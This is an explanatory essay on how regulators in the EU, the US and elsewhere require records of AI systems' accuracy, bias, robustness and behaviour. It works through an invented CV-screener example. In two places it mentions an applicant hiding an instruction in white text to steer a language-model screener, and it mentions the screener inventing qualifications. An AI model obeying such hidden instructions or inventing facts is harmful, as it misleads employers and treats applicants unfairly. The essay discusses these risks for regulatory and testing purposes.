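# Documenting the behaviour, bias, accuracy and robustness of AI systems for regulators

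## What must be recorded, by whom and for whom

In AI regulation, documentation means the written evidence of how an AI system performs and how its makers found that out. A company that sells software for sorting job applications may have to record what the software is for, what data went into it and how often it picks out suitable people. It may also have to record whether the software does worse for some groups of applicants and how it handles CVs in an unfamiliar format. The European Union, South Korea, China and parts of the United States all have such rules, which differ a good deal. One of the fullest sets is in the EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, meaning those in a listed sensitive use, such as recruitment, or in certain regulated products.

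### Why the law asks for records

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, and a patient inspector can read them. If a program rejects everyone with under two years' experience, some line of code contains that rule. In machine learning, developers write a general program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure then sets those numbers so that the program's outputs fit a large collection of examples, called the training data. (*Article 3* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, also defines training data by its use in fitting "learnable parameters".) After training, nobody can point to a line of code that decides what happens to a nurse returning to work after five years at home, because the decision depends on millions or billions of parameters.

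Publishing a model's parameters helps less than one might hope. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on recruitment systems that use large language models. They count the inaccessibility of the algorithm as a problem even for open-source models. An open model does allow extra evidence, such as an analysis of which features of a CV weigh most in the score, but that analysis comes from probing the model in various ways and is far from a direct reading of its rules.

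So the evidence has to come from testing the system on cases and counting how often its answers match the right ones. An authority that did not run the test needs an account of it. "The screener was right 87% of the time" is almost useless to an inspector who does not know which applicants were in the test, who decided the right answers, which version of the software was tested, or whether the developers had already tuned it on those applicants.

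The European Commission's *Recital 71*, in the Act's preamble, lists the purposes of such records as tracing how a system was developed, verifying that it complies with the law, and monitoring it in use. Monitoring is why the file must stay current after the sale and why high-risk systems must also be able to log events automatically as they run.

### Who writes and who reads

The provider writes most of the documentation. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority, such as an employer that buys a CV screener. One company can be both, as when a bank builds a screener for its own personnel department.

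The provider's main record is the technical documentation, which can be long because it must show authorities that the system meets the legal requirements. Punzi and colleagues turned the seven articles and one annex at the core of the Act's high-risk regime into a checklist for recruitment systems, with 94 items and 488 questions to help developers work through them. Some of the questions cover everyday details, such as what format the CVs came in, which languages the system supports and how the developers chose the people who labelled the test data. The evidence the researchers suggest includes reports of ablation tests, in which developers remove one attribute from a CV and measure how much the score changes.

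Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, have the strongest powers of all the file's readers. The European Commission's *Article 74* entitles them to full access to the documentation and the training and testing data sets, as far as their tasks require. An authority can see source code only on a reasoned request, when it needs the code to judge compliance and when tests and checks based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Leaving source code until last is sensible for a trained model, since the code contains little of what the authority wants to know.

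Some systems must also pass a conformity assessment by an officially recognised outside organisation, which the Act calls a notified body, before they are sold. This assessment checks that the system meets the requirements. *Article 11* in the European Commission's edition requires a file clear and complete enough for both authorities and notified bodies to make that judgement. Under the Commission's text of *Article 43*, the provider of a recruitment system, such as a CV screener, carries out the assessment itself, so the first outsider to open the file may be an inspector following up a complaint, perhaps years after the test.

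Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that choosing how to measure a system involves value judgements, for instance about how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to raise a false alarm. Outsiders such as that inspector have limited access and resources, which makes these judgements harder for them to assess. A file that gives the scores without the reasons for choosing them would not help an outsider much.

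A deployer needs something shorter and more practical. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the deployer can expect, and the circumstances that may lower it. They must also cover foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, performance for specific groups of people. If a provider tested its hiring screener only on office jobs, an employer about to use it to hire warehouse staff should be able to learn that from the instructions.

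A rejected applicant, by contrast, wants to know what happened in one particular case. Where a decision significantly affects a person, *Article 86* in the European Commission's edition gives that person the right to have the deployer explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) reads this right closely and finds that neither part covers the system's internal processing. The first part concerns where the output entered the procedure and how much it decided, and the second concerns the substance of what the humans decided.

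Test results would not answer the applicant's question anyway. If a screener finds 80% of qualified people, the applicant still cannot tell from that figure whether they were among the 20% it missed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore separates the two kinds of record. System documentation, including metrics and limits, is for regulators and auditors, while the explanation of a single result is for the affected person and whoever adjudicates the dispute.

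Providers also rely on other companies' documentation, and they don't always get the information they need. Many systems now run on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, supplied by another company. That supplier writes a detailed technical file, but only the EU's AI Office and national authorities can demand it. The company building the screener gets what Punzi and colleagues call a strict subset, mostly high-level information about the model and the origin of its data. Yet the law holds this company responsible for the finished screener. The Act provides for written agreements between the two companies to fill this gap. The AI Office may recommend voluntary standard terms for them, but it had published none when Punzi and colleagues wrote their paper.

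### Four properties

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that accuracy in the Act means how well a system performs the job its makers designed it for. Statisticians use the word more narrowly, for the share of all answers that are correct. That share is one possible measure of how well a system does its job, but often a poor one.

Bias concerns the people for whom the system does worse. A screener can do well on average and still overlook most of the good applicants in a small group, because a small group hardly affects the average.

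Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change. For example, a CV screener might receive scanned CVs or applications in a second language, or the supplier of its underlying model might update the model overnight.

Behaviour covers whatever else the system does. A language model that scores CVs might also credit an applicant with a degree that isn't on the CV, or follow an instruction that an applicant hid in white text. Testers can study accuracy, bias and robustness largely by comparing the system's answers with known correct ones. To study behaviour, they first have to think of what to look for, so the record is limited by what the people who planned the tests thought of.

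### A worked example

In this invented example, a provider tests a CV screener on 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 are qualified. The screener recommends 250 applicants, of whom 160 are qualified. Each applicant belongs to one of two groups, A or B, which could be two sexes, age bands or ethnic groups.

The 1,000 applications are the test set, which consists of examples with known answers that the developers kept out of training. The answers are known because somebody, say a panel of recruiters, read every application and decided who was qualified, so the panel's mistakes carry over into every figure below. The test set must be kept separate because a model can do very well on examples it was trained on and badly on new ones. *Article 3* accordingly defines testing data as data used for an independent evaluation before the system goes on sale, and uses the term validation data for the examples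 that developers use to tune a system. Developers can easily end up tuning on the test set, for example by trying twenty versions of a screener on it and keeping the best one. That version's score will then probably overstate how well it works.

A yes/no decision has four possible outcomes. The screener can recommend a qualified person (a true positive) or an unqualified one (a false positive), and it can pass over a qualified person (a false negative) or an unqualified one (a true negative).

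| Invented test results | All applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Qualified | 200 | 170 | 30 |
| Recommended | 250 | 215 | 35 |
| True positives (qualified, recommended) | 160 | 139 | 21 |
| False positives (unqualified, recommended) | 90 | 76 | 14 |
| False negatives (qualified, passed over) | 40 | 31 | 9 |
| True negatives (unqualified, passed over) | 710 | 554 | 156 |

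A metric is a rule that turns counts like these into a single number. Three of them come up constantly:

- Recall is the share of true cases that the system finds. The screener finds 160 of the 200 qualified applicants, so its recall is 80%.
- Precision is the share of the system's positive answers that are right. Of its 250 recommendations 160 are qualified, which gives 64%.
- The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that the system wrongly marks as positive. There are 800 unqualified applicants and the screener recommends 90 of them, a little over 11%.

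Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the same 90 mistakes, the unqualified applicants the screener recommended. They make up 36% of its recommendations but only 11% of all unqualified applicants. A provider could truthfully report either percentage, and the second sounds much better. A recruiter who has to interview everyone on the list cares about precision, while a qualified applicant cares about recall.

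The screener is right about (160 + 710) / 1,000, or 87%, of applicants. This is only seven percentage points better than recommending nobody, which would score 80% because 800 of the applicants are unqualified.

The group columns can mislead in a similar way. The screener's answers are correct for 693 of the 800 people in group A (87%) and 177 of the 200 in group B (88.5%), which is slightly better for group B. But its recall is lower for group B. It finds 139 of the 170 qualified people in group A (82%) and 21 of the 30 in group B (70%), missing nine. Group B's share of correct answers is high mainly because the group has many unqualified applicants, most of whom the screener correctly passes over. Precision is also lower for group B (60% against 65%), as is the false positive rate (8% against 12%), so an unqualified applicant is more likely to be recommended in group A. The group B figures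 support only cautious conclusions, because the group has just 30 qualified people and two more correct recommendations would raise its recall from 70% to 77%.

### Recording a figure and reaching one

Documenting a property and reaching a required level of it are separate duties. A provider could include every number above in its technical documentation without anyone having decided whether 70% recall for group B is good enough. It can breach the first duty even if its screener is excellent, and the second even if its documentation is accurate.

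The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their systems' accuracy and to ensure that it reaches an "appropriate level". According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, providers must list and justify their metrics and report the expected accuracy overall and for the relevant groups. The Act gives no number for the appropriate level, and the researchers found no adopted standard, guideline or court ruling that supplies one. European standards bodies are drafting a harmonised technical standard on accuracy and robustness, which providers can follow to gain a presumption of compliance. The researchers expect it to deal mainly with procedure and to leave the acceptable level to providers and, ultimately, to the enforcement agencies.

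They are probably right, because the answer depends so much on the use. Recall can be lower in a screener that only decides which CVs a recruiter reads first than in one whose rejections are final. For now the provider has to pick a level and justify it in the file. Providers of recruitment systems have until 2 December 2027 to prepare for the high-risk rules, under an amendment made in July 2026, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

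## What the EU AI Act asks of high-risk systems

Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act set the requirements for high-risk systems, and most of them depend on one another. A provider has to work out what could go wrong before it can sensibly choose a metric, and it needs suitable test data for that metric to be of much use. The results go into the technical documentation and also inform the instructions for deployers.

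### From risks to test results

Article 9, in the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, requires providers to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. They must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, and take measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. The estimate must cover foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. For example, if a provider sells a CV screener only for deciding which applications a recruiter reads first, an obvious misuse is an employer rejecting the bottom half unread.

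Article 9 also requires the provider to define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" first, then test the system against them before sale. If the provider in the worked example had set a minimum recall of 75% in each group before testing, its screener would have failed, because it found only 21 of the 30 qualified people in group B, or 70%. A provider that chose its threshold after seeing the results could set it at 70% and pass.

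The article doesn't define "probabilistic". On one natural reading, the provider has to show that a good result is unlikely to be luck, which is much harder for small groups. A screener that finds 75% of qualified people in the long run would still find 26 or more out of 30 about one time in ten. To claim with 95% confidence that recall for group B exceeds 75%, the provider would need the screener to find at least 27 of the 30.

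Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and people the system is intended for. The provider must examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures against any it finds. A separate article lets the provider process sensitive personal data for this purpose under strict conditions.

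Article 10 requires providers to state what their data are supposed to measure. A provider might train a system to screen job applicants using past hiring decisions, assuming that the people hired were the best qualified. If the recruiters favoured graduates of a few universities, that assumption is wrong, and a test set drawn from the same decisions would not reveal the mistake.

Article 12 requires event logging, and Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system in use, including by noticing unexpected performance and overriding an output. Overseers should also know about automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's recommendations. A recruiter who knows that 36% of the candidates the screener recommends are unqualified is probably better protected against this bias than one who knows only that the screener is 87% accurate.

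The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its robustness rules cover errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or around it, such as a scanned CV with half a page missing. Its cybersecurity rules cover deliberate attacks, including inputs designed to make the model err, such as an instruction that an applicant hides in white text.

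Systems that keep learning after sale also need protection against feedback loops. If a screener recommends few people from group B, employers will hire few of them, and a model that learns from those hires may recommend even fewer.

The provider must keep the technical documentation, quality management records, any decisions by notified bodies and the declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on sale, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* sets out. The list does not include test data, and providers must delete any sensitive personal data they used to look for bias once they have corrected it. An inspector in the eighth year may therefore be unable to repeat a test, even with a full description of it.

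Monitoring after sale feeds back into risk management. According to the law firm CMS's summary of Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and keep evaluating whether it still complies. This is difficult for a CV screener because employers learn something about the people they interview but almost nothing about those they turn away. The provider can therefore estimate precision from real use but will struggle to estimate recall.

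### What goes into the file

Annex IV of the Act lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. Much of the list covers basic facts about the system, such as its version, its architecture and the hardware it runs on. The requirements on accuracy, bias, robustness and behaviour are few and short, and they leave much to the provider's judgement.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires providers to state the metrics they used to measure accuracy and robustness, and separately to explain why their performance metrics are appropriate for the particular system. The second requirement may be the most useful in the annex, because a provider that reported only that 87% of its screener's answers were correct would have to justify choosing that metric.

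The file must also contain metrics for "potentially discriminatory impacts", but the annex does not specify which ones. In the worked example, the provider could report recall, on which group B does worse, or the share of correct answers, on which group B does slightly better. A separate item limits this choice somewhat by requiring the degree of accuracy for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. But "accuracy" could mean either figure, so the justification of the metrics matters here too.

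The Act covers behaviour by requiring the provider to describe "foreseeable unintended outcomes", along with sources of risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. What is foreseeable changes over time. Developers now know that language models sometimes invent facts, so the provider of a screener built on one could hardly justify leaving out the risk that it invents qualifications. Missing a failure that nobody had yet reported would be easier to excuse.

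The annex also requires test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. A complete set of reports should let an inspector see whether the provider tuned its screener on the test set. The dates help the inspector check whether the provider set its thresholds before testing, provided that the risk management records are dated too.

The instructions for use, which deployers receive, overlap with this file only in part:

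| Evidence | Technical documentation, for authorities | Instructions for use, for deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Expected level, metrics and the reasons for choosing them | Expected level and metrics |
| Accuracy for specific groups | Yes | When appropriate |
| Discriminatory impacts | Metrics used to measure them | No separate entry |
| Robustness | Metrics and test procedures | Level tested and expected, and circumstances that may affect it |
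| Unintended outcomes | Foreseeable outcomes and sources of risk | Foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks |
| Test data | Main characteristics | Relevant information, when appropriate |
| Test logs and signed reports | All | None |

An employer can thus learn that the screener's recall is 80% without learning why the provider chose recall, or how many earlier versions did worse. It learns about the 70% figure for group B only if the provider considers that figure appropriate to include. I think the provider of a recruitment tool would find it hard to argue that the figure is not appropriate, since the Act lists recruitment as high-risk largely because of discrimination. The instructions are part of the technical documentation, so an authority can compare what the provider knew with what it told its customers.

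### An "appropriate" level

The Act sets no number for the appropriate level in Article 15 or the acceptable remaining risk in Article 9, so the provider makes the first judgement on both. Under Article 15, the Commission must also encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but these would help providers measure accuracy without determining how much is enough.

Article 8 of the Act ties compliance to the system's intended purpose and to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If most competing hiring systems found 90% of qualified applicants on comparable tests, a provider would have trouble defending one that found 80%. This comparison only works if providers measure the same thing on similar applicants, which nothing currently requires them to do.

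The Act gives even less guidance on gaps between groups. Article 10 requires providers to look for bias in their data, and Annex IV requires them to report accuracy by group. But Article 15 mentions bias only in connection with feedback loops, and it sets no limit on how far recall for group B may fall below recall for group A. Discrimination law also applies, but it does not set a threshold for recall either.

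The Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Taken literally, this would require providers to keep improving their systems indefinitely. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions, which they say earlier research had largely neglected.

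No single number would suit both medical devices and CV screeners, and the legislators left the detail to technical standards.

### The standards that were meant to fill the gap

A system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply only once the European Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof, since an authority then has to show that the system does not comply. According to the Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, the presumption applies only to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers.

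The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data, accuracy and robustness. Their joint committee, JTC 21, brings together experts from industry, academia and civil society. Bias is not a separate area. The closest is the governance and quality of datasets, and the Act similarly includes the search for bias in its data requirements.

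The committee fell badly behind schedule. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and originally wanted them by the end of April 2025, which would have given providers more than a year to apply them before the high-risk rules took effect in August 2026. By October 2025, CEN and CENELEC had resorted to what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures. They asked for a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

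The first standard written for the Act, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management systems, meaning the procedures and responsibilities a company uses to control how it designs, tests and corrects its products. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. An older international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, also covers AI management, but the Commission considers its goals and definitions too different from the Act's for it to serve the same purpose.

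EN 18286 helps a provider organise its testing, but it does not specify whether the provider of a CV screener should report recall or precision, or whether 70% for group B is good enough. The standards on accuracy, robustness and bias cover those questions, and they were still drafts when EN 18286 came out. Accuracy and robustness fall under prEN 18229 ("pr" marks a draft). Its parts were renumbered during 2026, so a part number in an older article may refer to a different text.

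Outsiders can't easily follow the drafting of the standards. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) says that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements and refers readers who want details to their national standards body.

Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must list any harmonised standards the provider followed. If there are none to follow, the provider must instead describe in detail how it met each requirement, and the delay means that providers have to do this for accuracy and robustness. Even after a standard is published, the Commission reviews it before citing it, which took about three months for EN 18286. If the accuracy standard were published at the end of 2026 and its review took as long, providers of recruitment systems would have roughly eight months left to apply it.

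### The new timetable and the lighter duties

They have that much time only because the EU postponed the deadline. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as the main reasons. The act is dated 8 July 2026. Other dates circulate, probably because Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

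The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Both dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the remaining standards are unfinished.

If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a screener before December 2027, it can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore buy a screener in 2029 that has no technical documentation under the Act. How often this happens will depend on what counts as a significant change. Many screeners run on language models that their suppliers replace every few months, and I think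 switching to a new model would probably count.

The original Act allowed small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) to simplify the information they supply under Annex IV, and the amendment extends this to small mid-caps. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines small mid-caps as companies larger than SMEs that have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. The Commission must produce a form for the simplified information, and notified bodies must accept it.

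The simplified form must still cover the elements of Annex IV. Measuring recall is no easier for a small firm than for a large one, and how useful the short file is to an inspector will depend on whether the form keeps the test results and the reasons for the metrics. Small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies may also simplify parts of their quality management, which previously only the very smallest firms could do.

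Several other changes affect who writes the documentation and who can obtain it:

- A company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for example by selling a general writing assistant as a CV screener, becomes its provider. The original provider must now hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It escapes these duties if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.
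- Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, request the documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider if necessary. They keep any power they have under other laws to ask the company directly.
- The EU's AI Office, and not a national authority, supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If a model developer sold its own CV screener, the AI Office would be the one to inspect the file.

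The amendment also loosened the rules for monitoring plans. The older wording, given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, required the Commission to adopt a binding template by February 2026. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before providers of recruitment systems need their plans. This gives providers more flexibility but may make it harder for authorities to compare plans.

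The Act may impose fewer duties for AI in regulated products. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as Articles 9 to 15, and product law can then replace the Act's requirements there. Machinery has already moved to a separate regime, under which the Commission will add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules.

### Who may assess their own system

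Recruitment, like education and credit scoring, is one of many Annex III uses for which the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks its quality management system against the Act, examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies, and verifies that it developed the system as the documentation describes.

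Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the exception within Annex III. Under the European Commission's text of Article 43, their providers may choose self-assessment only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt itself. Otherwise they must go to a notified body. The missing accuracy and robustness standards therefore matter more for biometric systems than for recruitment systems, because without them or common specifications, providers cannot choose self-assessment.

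In the external assessment procedure, the notified body examines the technical documentation and the quality management system, and afterwards keeps the quality management system under surveillance, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII*. The notified body can therefore review the documentation critically before the system is sold, but it has the same difficulty as the provider in deciding what level of accuracy is appropriate.

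AI in regulated products goes through the assessment procedure set by the relevant product law. Some of these laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment if they apply harmonised standards. The 2026 amendment keeps that option, but manufacturers must also have applied standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so EN 18286 alone would not be enough.

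A substantial modification triggers a new assessment. A system that keeps learning does not need a new one for changes that the provider planned in advance and described, with their effect on performance, in the original technical documentation. The Commission can extend outside assessment to recruitment and the other uses that providers currently assess themselves. In doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. There is no record yet of how well self-assessment works under these rules, because they have not started to apply.

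### Private committees and public law

Harmonised standards have long been part of European product safety law, and the AI Act also uses them to attest compliance with fundamental rights. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that they had never been used for this before. Engineers can test whether a plug overheats and will mostly agree on what counts as too hot. But how many more qualified people a screening system may miss in one group than in another is partly a question of fairness, and technical expertise gives a standards committee no special authority to answer it.

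Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, took the matter to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the group complained that the standards bodies did not publish participants' names or meeting minutes, and that the process did not balance the interests involved. Companies can afford to send staff to years of committee meetings more easily than charities or trade unions can, so an imbalance would be a serious problem even if every participant acted in good faith.

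The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use its influence to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and publicised this request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her suggestions do not oblige CEN and CENELEC to open their meetings.

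Supporters of standards reply that somebody has to turn words like "appropriate" into something a tester can apply. An article in The European Files, written from the standards organisations' side, argues that standards turn abstract legislation into measurable criteria through a consensus process that includes industry, academia, smaller firms and representatives of society. Following the standards is voluntary, and providers can show compliance in other ways. But the presumption of compliance is a strong incentive to follow them, especially for biometric systems, where doing without standards means paying for an outside assessment.

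Both sides have a point, and how much each matters depends on what the standards contain. A committee of specialists is well suited to deciding how to build a test set or calculate a confidence interval, but much less clearly suited to deciding what gap between groups the law should tolerate. If the accuracy standard deals mainly with procedure, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect, each provider will set that gap itself, with less outside participation than the committees have, and record the decision in a file that the public cannot read.

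## What American, Korean and Chinese regulators ask

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU AI Act, so the records a company must keep about an AI system depend on its industry. The maker of a tumour detector answers to the medical regulator, a bank with a credit model to its supervisors, and a seller of hiring software mostly to states and cities. South Korea has a single national law similar to the EU's but much less detailed. China has a standard for chatbots and similar services that sets the number of test questions and the required pass rate.

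The American rules for bank models and hospital software, and Colorado's rules for consequential decisions, all changed during 2026 and now require less or soon will.

### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most AI-enabled medical devices before anyone can sell them in the United States, so a regulator usually reads their documentation before the sale, unlike the documentation for a European CV screener. The manufacturer writes a marketing submission, and FDA reviewers can send it back with questions.

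The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* recommends what such a submission should contain. Manufacturers should test on data that represent the intended patients and report performance overall and by subgroup, such as sex, age and race. An appendix gives an example of a model card, a short structured document stating a model's purpose, test results and limits. Another appendix puts the card in the summary of a 510(k), the most common type of submission. Unlike Europe's technical documentation, these summaries are public, so a hospital could look up how well a device works for women over 70.

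These recommendations are still a draft from January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising them is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. Even the final text will not be binding, but a manufacturer that omits what reviewers expect is likely to wait longer for permission to sell.

The FDA sets no general minimum for accuracy. In a 510(k) submission, however, the manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, which provides at least some basis for comparison. That comparison is weaker if the older device was tested on different patients. Performance can also decline over several generations if each new device is slightly worse than the one before, even though no single comparison shows a large drop.

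The rules on updates are further along, and the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final. Developers often improve a model by retraining it, but a significant change to a medical device normally needs a new submission. Under the guidance, the manufacturer can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one, though other changes may still need one, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

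Suppose a company sells software that detects eye disease and wants to retrain it for a new camera. Its plan might commit it to testing each new version on fresh images from 1,000 patients, and to releasing that version only if it finds at least 90% of cases overall and at least 87% in every age group. The company proposes these thresholds, but the FDA sees them before the company tests the new version, so the company can't adjust them to fit the results. Testing on fresh images each time also keeps the company from gradually tuning its software to one test set.

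Generative AI fits this scheme less well. A detector outputs yes or no, so testers can count its mistakes. Software that writes a paragraph about a patient can be wrong in ways that nobody listed beforehand. The FDA (2026) asked in an August discussion paper how it should evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards, and Taylor reports that the agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI.

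### Models in American banks

Banks used statistical models to set credit limits and estimate losses long before employers used language models in hiring. In 2011, US bank supervisors issued guidance on the risks of relying on such statistical models, usually called SR 11-7 after the Federal Reserve's letter number. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning that competent people who did not build the model and have no stake in its approval should examine it critically and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

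The independent validators checked whether the model's design and data made sense, monitored whether it kept working in use, and compared its predictions with what happened. If a model gave each borrower in a group a 5% chance of default, for example, about 5% of the group should have defaulted. The bank also had to document the model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked, what it assumed and where it might fail.

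The validators could be employees of the same bank, so this was not an outside audit. Still, someone had to read the record critically before any government examiner arrived, which self-assessment under the EU Act does not guarantee. The comparison with real outcomes was incomplete, much as it is for CV screeners, because a bank learns whether its borrowers repaid but not whether the people it turned down would have.

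On 17 April 2026 three federal agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the new text to them in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text keeps validation, monitoring and outcomes analysis, as well as advice on checking models bought from vendors. RegAlert's summary, *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also lists independent challenge and documentation throughout a model's life.

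The biggest change is that banks face less supervisory pressure to follow these principles. The OCC states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The 2011 text was not law either, but Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers relied on it heavily. A bank's validation team now has a weaker answer when a manager asks what happens if the bank skips validation.

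The new guidance is also narrower. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional machine-learning model that scores loan applications but not a language model that reads the same applications. It also wouldn't help an American bank building a recruitment tool on a language model, like the bank that Punzi and colleagues worked with. The agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, which may lead to new guidance.

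Neither version sets a required level of accuracy. Unequal treatment of borrowers comes under fair-lending law, which is separate.

### Predictive tools in hospital software

Many American hospitals use software that predicts which patients are developing sepsis or will soon be readmitted. These tools are often built into the electronic health record system. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies such systems, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. When the ONC (2024) revised its certification rules, it required developers to disclose facts about their predictive tools. The rule applied to software that supports more than 96% of hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

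Since January 2025, developers have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post on health-care AI, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performs and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. They include measures of validity and fairness, both on data from the same source as the training data and on data from elsewhere. A sepsis model that works well in the hospital where it was trained may do much worse in another. The rule also required developers to manage the tools' risks, but it set no minimum standard for performance.

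ONC is abolishing these requirements. In December 2025, its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed dropping 34 of the 60 certification criteria and removing all the "model card" duties from a criterion it would keep. The final rule drops only 14 criteria but still removes the model cards, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, gives 28 December 2026 as the main effective date. In early December, the duty therefore still applies for about three more weeks.

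According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the change. Some pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software.

The opponents have the stronger argument. A doctor treating a patient with suspected sepsis has no time to study a validation report, but the committee that bought the tool does. Hospitals can't rely on the FDA for this information either, because many of these tools fall outside its review. They can still demand the 31 facts in their contracts. A large hospital group will probably get them, but a small rural hospital may have to accept what the vendor offers.

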